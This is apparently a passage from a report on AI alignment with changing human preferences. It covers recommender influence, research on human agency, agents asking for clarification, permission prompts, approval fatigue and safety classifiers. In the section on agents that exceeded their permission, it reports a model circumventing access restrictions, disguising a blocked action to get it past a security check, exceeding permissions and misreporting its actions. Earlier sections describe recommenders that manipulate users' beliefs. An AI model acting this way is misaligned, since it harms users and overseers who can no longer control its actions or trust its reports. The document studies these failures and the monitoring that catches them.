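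Serving a person's original preferences can even change them for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, scored at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps him writing because his earlier self would approve.

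### Limiting a system's influence

A system that plans only one or two steps ahead would not show the original Bob theories, because the total value of doing so is −100 over one step, 0 over two, and positive only over three or more. But short plans encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people distrust later recommendations, so a system that ignores the future will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period removes every incentive to influence people.

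The paper compares eight possible objectives. Some rely on the preferences a person would have developed without the system. This approach allows for natural change, but it gives up any improvement the system might have brought about, which would be a strange restriction on a teacher or therapist. It can still reward harmful influence, as in the case of the poet.

A designer also cannot tell good influence from bad by looking at the numbers. Suppose the recommender shows Bob difficult music, which he dislikes at first and comes to love. The table could be the same, yet many people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their own example can seem desirable if a different story is attached to the same mathematics.

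Under their proposed fix, the system may follow a plan only if every self the person could become judges it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the permitted plans, it chooses one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. A relaxation exercise worth 5 to the original Bob and 20 to the believer would pass, even if it changed him a little. The conspiracy theories would fail because the original Bob objects.

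The difficult music would fail this rule too. A single possible self who objects can block a plan, so in many settings the system could not act. The rule also requires a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for an assistant that people already consult every day. Applying it also requires knowing every state a person could reach. Carroll and colleagues assume this knowledge throughout, and they argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the conflict between selves remains even when the system has complete information about them.

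### Losing control while getting what one asked for

Under the objectives discussed so far, a change in a person matters only through its effect on how they rate the results. People may also care about keeping the ability to direct their own lives. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system can erode this ability while doing what people intend. They use "agency" to mean the capacity to control one's present and future goals, which depends on being able to predict the results of one's actions and to change the world.

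Their argument starts from the claim that people's intentions depend on their biology, their society and, increasingly, the advice they get from AI systems. A system that has to satisfy those intentions can succeed by finding out what people want or by steering them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Each recommendation may remove a few alternatives from consideration, until a person who feels in full control is choosing among very few. This can happen without the system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

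Mitelut and colleagues support the argument by simulating people advised by truthful systems that never coerce them. In the simulations, small chance biases in the advice could grow and leave people with fewer options. The systems could also change people's values drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This is plausible because steady pushes add up, while random ones mostly cancel out. If random events push an opinion up or down by 0.1 every day, they typically move it by about 1.9 over a year. A steady push of only 0.01 a day in one direction moves it by 3.65 over the same period.

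Mitelut and colleagues anticipate the objection that anyone who asks for a clean room or a cure for cancer also intends to keep control of their life, so a system that took this control away would not be following their intent. They answer that preserving agency has to be a separate and primary goal, and that most AI safety research doesn't treat it as one. The objection is sound when the person makes the request, but following their intent protects their control less if the system later weakens their wish to decide for themselves. Giving up a choice isn't always a loss, though, since someone who lets an assistant plan every meal may prefer to think about other things.

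The proposed fix is to penalise a system for reducing people's agency, separately from rewarding it for doing what they ask, and perhaps to put a fixed limit on how far it may influence their values. This requires a measure of agency. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to assess agency because people are poor judges of how much control they have, and they discuss how much computation this would take for many people. The measure would itself be a proxy objective, since a system could score well by keeping many options formally open while still steering everyone to the same one.

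### People who are still learning what they want

Nobody has manipulated the new family on the delivery route, but they have never lived with vans outside their window. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system can infer by watching people who are still learning what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering a liking for thrillers. In the paper's model, the person's true preferences are fixed. The person sees how rewarding each choice turned out to be, while the system sees only the choices and has to estimate the true preferences as it goes along. The researchers prove how well it can do this under two assumptions about how people learn.

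One assumption is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, someone whose average regret per choice approaches zero as they make more choices. Regret is the total amount by which their choices fall short of always making the single best choice. For example, if a viewer's regret is 20 after 100 films and 200 after 10,000, the total has grown but the average has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02 per film.

A system can learn to recommend what such a person likes best by recommending whatever they chose last. If each film's value lies between 0 and 1, the system's first recommendation falls short of the best film by at most 1, and each later recommendation is as good as the choice it copies. The system's total shortfall is therefore at most 1 more than the person's own regret.

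But the system may never learn how the person values the options she doesn't choose. For example, a viewer who watches a thriller every night may love thrillers and hate all other films, or she may enjoy every kind equally. She behaves the same way and has no regret in either case. Whatever the system guesses about her other tastes, it will be wrong by a fixed amount every night in at least one of the two cases, so its total error grows in proportion to time. This error would affect her recommendations only if the service ran out of thrillers.

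Under the other assumption people make informative mistakes. A "Boltzmann-rational" learner chooses option a with a probability proportional to e^(β × estimated value of a), which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula with a factor β for consistency. The person's estimates have to approach the true values over time. A system can then work backwards from how often the person chooses each option:

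estimated value of a = (log share of a − average log share) / β

Suppose a viewer's choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and β is 1. The formula gives values of about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Only the gaps between these values matter, and they show how the viewer ranks the three genres and how strongly the viewer prefers one to another. The early choices were experiments, but later choices come to outnumber them, so the system's average error shrinks towards zero.

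This table shows what each kind of learner lets the system recover.

| What the system tries to learn | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Bound conjectured |
| The person's probability of choosing each option | Impossible in general | Bound conjectured |
| The value of every option | Impossible in general | Guaranteed, but slow for rare choices |

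The last guarantee gets weaker as people get better at choosing. If β were 10, the same viewer would pick a comedy only once for every 1,024 thrillers, and the system would need thousands of observations to learn anything about comedies. The conjectured bounds in the right-hand column would not get weaker when some options are rarely chosen.

Modelling people as learners therefore only partly corrects the mistake of treating their first attempts as their settled wishes. A preference query could fill some of the gaps. For example, the system could ask the viewer what she would watch if there were no thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study only a system that observes, and leave open what it could gain by acting through the person. They also acknowledge that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need exact knowledge of how good each option is, which people with limited time and attention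 don't have.

The assumption that true preferences stay fixed is harder to correct. If Bob watches more conspiracy videos each week, he may be discovering a taste he always had, or the recommender may be giving him a new one. His choices look the same either way. A system that assumes he is learning what he likes will treat his latest choices, including those it caused, as the best evidence of what he wanted all along. This would be another wrong model of people, which can lead a system to dismiss their objections as mistakes.

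### Are preferences the right target?

If people's choices can reflect ignorance, flattery or influence, perhaps AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values, and that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected by the system would negotiate and agree on those standards. A good doctor gives patients bad news even if they would rate the conversation poorly, and an assistant could have a similar duty. Wu sees the experiment with swapped choices as consistent with such arguments.

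The GPT-4o episode offers some support for the proposal. OpenAI's written standard for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Testers who knew that standard well were among those who sensed a problem while ordinary users were giving the new version good ratings.

People still have to use their judgement to write a standard, decide whether a particular answer meets it, and notice when it no longer suits those it is meant to serve. They can misjudge what they can't see, and an AI system may have shaped their opinions before they begin negotiating the standard. Developers who replace preferences with standards still have to ask people questions, but about what an assistant owes them rather than what they like. OpenAI's written standard did not stop the sycophantic update from reaching the public, and the company withdrew the update only after seeing how people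 used it and hearing what they said.

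## Do today's AI agents ask, and can people keep up?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, so unlike a chatbot that only produces text, it can run code, send messages, delete files or spend money. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. One sentence of instructions can lead to hundreds of actions, so the agent has to fill in many details that the user didn't give.

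### Where people's wishes enter

People can influence an agent in five main ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts.

| Input | Who usually gives it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training rounds | Raters and developers | The model itself, and so every later task |
| Written specification | The developer | What the developer trains and tests for |
| Instructions | The company that runs the agent, and its users | Every task that starts with those instructions |
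| Answer to a permission prompt | The user | Whether one action goes ahead |
| Answer to a question | The user | The rest of the current task |

Developers usually freeze a model's weights, the settings it learned in training, before release, so nothing a user says during a task changes them. If a user tells an agent never to email clients on a Friday, that instruction joins the text the model reads before each action, and it can affect everything the agent does for the rest of the session. In a new session without that instruction, the agent may email clients on Fridays again.

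The user's preference therefore matters within the task, but it doesn't change the objective the model was trained on. If training rewarded completed tasks and gave no credit for questions, an agent that had ten questions answered by one user would be no more likely to ask the next user anything. Changing that would take another round of training, perhaps with the conversation included in the data.

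Some answers outlast a session because the user saves them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets people click "don't ask again" when it asks to run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either saved an approval this way for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or used a mode that skips all permission checks. A saved approval stays in force until the user removes it, even if their wishes change.

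### How often agents ask

The best figures on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covering late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent stops.

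Roughly half of Claude Code's stops were about what the user wanted. In 35% of stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. Another 11% were requests for approval, and most of the others were requests for test results, passwords or access. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through.

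These figures show that a leading agent does ask, and that it asks more when more is uncertain. They don't show how often it should have asked and didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that a planning feature in the product may affect the numbers. Claude itself also classified the stops and interruptions.

New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this, together with the rise in interruptions, as users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

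People oversaw agents less on complex tasks, where the agents had more to decide. In software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But less involvement doesn't always mean worse results. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

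### Can training teach an agent to ask?

Many tests of agents score only whether the agent used its tools correctly, so they give no credit for a good question. One exception is When2Call, a 2025 benchmark that makes a model choose between using a tool, asking a follow-up question and declining. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites it along with research that traces guessing to how language models learn. A model trained to predict the next word learns to fill gaps with something likely, so it tends to supply a missing detail itself. In other work the paper cites, researchers trained agents on example conversations in which the agent asked for clarification, and found that models need such examples to learn to recognise a vague request.

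Their own experiment used a simulated office assistant with contacts, a calendar, email and a task list. The model's instructions were to ask when it lacked information it needed, and to get confirmation before doing anything irreversible. In two kinds of test task, the user mentioned a first name that two contacts shared. The model had to ask which contact the user meant before changing anything, and even a correct guess counted as a failure.

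A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0% on both kinds of task, as did all nine trained versions for which the paper reports these scores. In meeting requests, one trained version invited the wrong person 22 times out of 45, about the rate expected from a coin toss. The training material included cases where the right response was to ask for a missing detail, and some versions also trained on examples of wrong guesses. This training did not carry over to details that were present but ambiguous.

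Asking for confirmation was easier to teach, but only for familiar tools. In 498 office tasks, the untrained model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation, and the first trained version took none. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the models in an online shop whose tools had never appeared in training. In 547 shop tasks, the untrained model took 7 unconfirmed irreversible actions, the first two trained versions took 37 and 24, and another took 64. When asked to buy something, the first two often paid without asking first. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. Labelling each tool with its effects and varying the names in training reduced the count only from 24 to 19.

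Training taught the agent not to ask when users didn't want to be asked. When users said there was no need to check before cancelling an event, the untrained model succeeded only 32% of the time, while the trained versions succeeded at least 96% of the time.

Larger models probably handle ambiguous names better, and Claude Code's record shows that language models can ask. But an agent that asks reliably in its developer's tests may still guess when the uncertainty takes a different form or when a customer connects it to a new tool.

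### Agents that exceeded their permission

A permission prompt is useful only if the agent accepts the answer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experimental model, built to work alone for very long periods, that often looked for a way around restrictions, where earlier models would stop and return to the user. In one internal test, the model was told to post results only in the company's chat system, but the guidelines of the benchmark it was working on called for publishing them. It followed the guidelines, spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and published the results.

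When two instructions conflict, it is natural to ask which one the user prefers, and a single question would have settled the matter. In another case, asking would not have helped because the model knew the limit. It disguised something that a security check had blocked, and openly said it was doing so to get it past the check.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It concluded that approving actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. When a model loses track of an instruction, a preference that the user stated clearly and still holds can stop affecting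 its actions within hours.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. These are the company's own judgements, and replaying known failures can't show how the monitor would handle new ones.

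In a second case, in September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended in tests to exceed its permissions without checking back. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of its actions. Such inaccuracy would make later correction less effective, because a user who reads a false report has no reason to object.

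Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which like Rai draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that stops to ask leaves the task unfinished, as does one that gives up, so training that penalises unfinished work could discourage asking as well as giving up. OpenAI had not established whether this was the cause and planned to investigate.

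### Approval fatigue

Even if an agent always waits for permission, somebody has to read its requests. If one person runs 20 agents and each requests approval every five minutes, a request arrives every 15 seconds on average. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The guarantee for regularly updated objectives requires people to check before the system has moved too far, which they can't do if they don't have time to read the requests.

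Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour was under study, and approving the command had no real effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

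Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that its safeguards can resist malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

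Inattentive approval undermines the case for deference in the off-switch game too. For the file-deleting assistant with a 1% chance of doing harm, waiting for an owner who was wrong 5% of the time beat acting at once, which was worth 8.90. Now suppose the owner refuses 13.6% of harmful deletions, as the testers did, and 3% of harmless ones, which is roughly how often Claude Code users refuse any prompt. Waiting is then worth

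0.99 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.864 × 100 = 8.74

This is less than the value of deleting the files without asking. So an assistant that tires its owner with prompts can lose its reason to consult the owner, even if its objective is exactly right.

### Asking only about consequential steps

One response is to save people's attention for the actions that matter most. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which relies on the classifier, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a procedure in which read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project go ahead at once, while almost everything else goes to the classifier. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged.

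If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over the decisions. Anthropic says Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The person with 20 agents would then get a request every two and a quarter minutes instead of every 15 seconds.

In an early evaluation on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed about nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed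 code change as permission to overwrite the code's history.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

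The classifier reads the user's messages, so it can take account of changes in what the user wants. If the user writes halfway through a session that the agent must leave shared files alone, the classifier can apply this to every later action. The designers also tested a version that saw only the agent's actions, which missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

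However, the classifier checks for danger and lack of authorisation, so it won't detect that the user no longer wants the task done. If someone no longer wants a report in the style they first described, the agent's edits still pass without a question because each one is harmless. The change of mind affects the work only if the user happens to be watching and says something. The classifier is also designed to block a few actions, such as sending confidential data outside the company, even if the user asks for them. The user has to leave auto mode or do these things personally.

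### Approving a plan

An agent might batch many decisions into one by presenting a plan with all its questions at the start, then working through it alone. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so people evidently engage with plans. A plan also shows the purpose of each step, so it could expose a harmful sequence whose steps look harmless one at a time.

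The two percentages don't come from an experiment on batching, though. A plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command, and people lose little by rejecting one early. The comparison also doesn't show that people reading plans catch more of the dangerous steps.

Batching also makes people decide earlier, when they know least. Suppose Alice approves a plan to book a flight, then a hotel near the airport, then a hire car. If the only affordable flight lands at a different airport, her approval of the hotel is no longer a good guide to what she wants. If she changes her mind after approving the plan, the agent learns of it only at its next planned stop or when she interrupts. The agent therefore needs to check with her when circumstances depart from the plan, which again depends on the agent noticing the change.

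### AI judges and learned preferences

Developers can also reduce the demand on people by having a model judge outputs. In AI feedback, a language model evaluates outputs, often against written principles. Constitutional AI, a training method introduced in 2022, uses such principles and has the model criticise its own answers. Developers can instead train a model of preferences on people's past choices.

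In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches on the question of what an agent should do after causing harm. In one scenario, an agent has posted a file of employees' private details in a company's public channel. It could just delete the message, or also check who has access, send the file to the right people and explain the mistake. Each further step takes time, and users may disagree about which are worthwhile.

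The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They used the explanations to identify eight criteria, including speed, thoroughness, avoidance of new harms and respect for the user's choices. They then collected judgements from 230 people on 1,130 pairs of plans. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence.

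Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and they often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would make two people agree half the time, a kappa of 0.15 means they agreed on 57.5% of pairs. Li and colleagues see the disagreement as a real difference in values, but some of it could equally come from haste or the difficulty of judging a written plan for somebody else's computer.

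Even so, the judgements were useful. The team built 50 recovery tasks in a simulated desktop computer and had a language model propose ten plans for each. The plan was then chosen either by a second language model, GPT-4.1, using the eight written criteria, or by a small reward model trained on the 1,130 judgements. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the chosen plan, and people compared the results with those of the same agent without this help.

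| How the agent chose its plan | Estimated chance that people prefer its recovery to the unaided agent's |
|---|---|
| AI judge with written criteria | 61% |
| Reward model trained on human judgements | 67% |

The advantage was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps to repair the damage. The underlying ratings imply that people would prefer the reward model's recoveries to the AI judge's about 56% of the time, a small lead. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned how much each criterion matters in different situations, while the AI judge had to guess.

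The two methods respond differently to a change in what people want. Suppose a hospital decides after a data leak that informing patients matters more than speed. If an AI judge reads written criteria each time it chooses, someone can add a sentence to them and the judge will take it into account in its next choice. The reward model would keep favouring speed until people supplied new comparisons and developers retrained it. But new comparisons can pick up a shift in priorities that nobody has put into words. When AI feedback shapes a model's weights during training, developers have to retrain the model after revising the principles.

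Neither version of the recovery agent models individual users. The reward model pools the choices of 230 people, so a user who would rather wait for a thorough repair gets the quick repair that most of those people favoured. Li and colleagues leave tailoring recovery to each person's risk tolerance for future work. A model of one user would need that user's judgements, and the user would have to keep supplying them as their preferences changed.

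How much people want to be consulted also depends on the situation. Respect for the user's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental health support or who may access a system than in most others. A learned model of preferences could therefore help an agent decide when to stop and ask, and which plan to choose when it can't ask.
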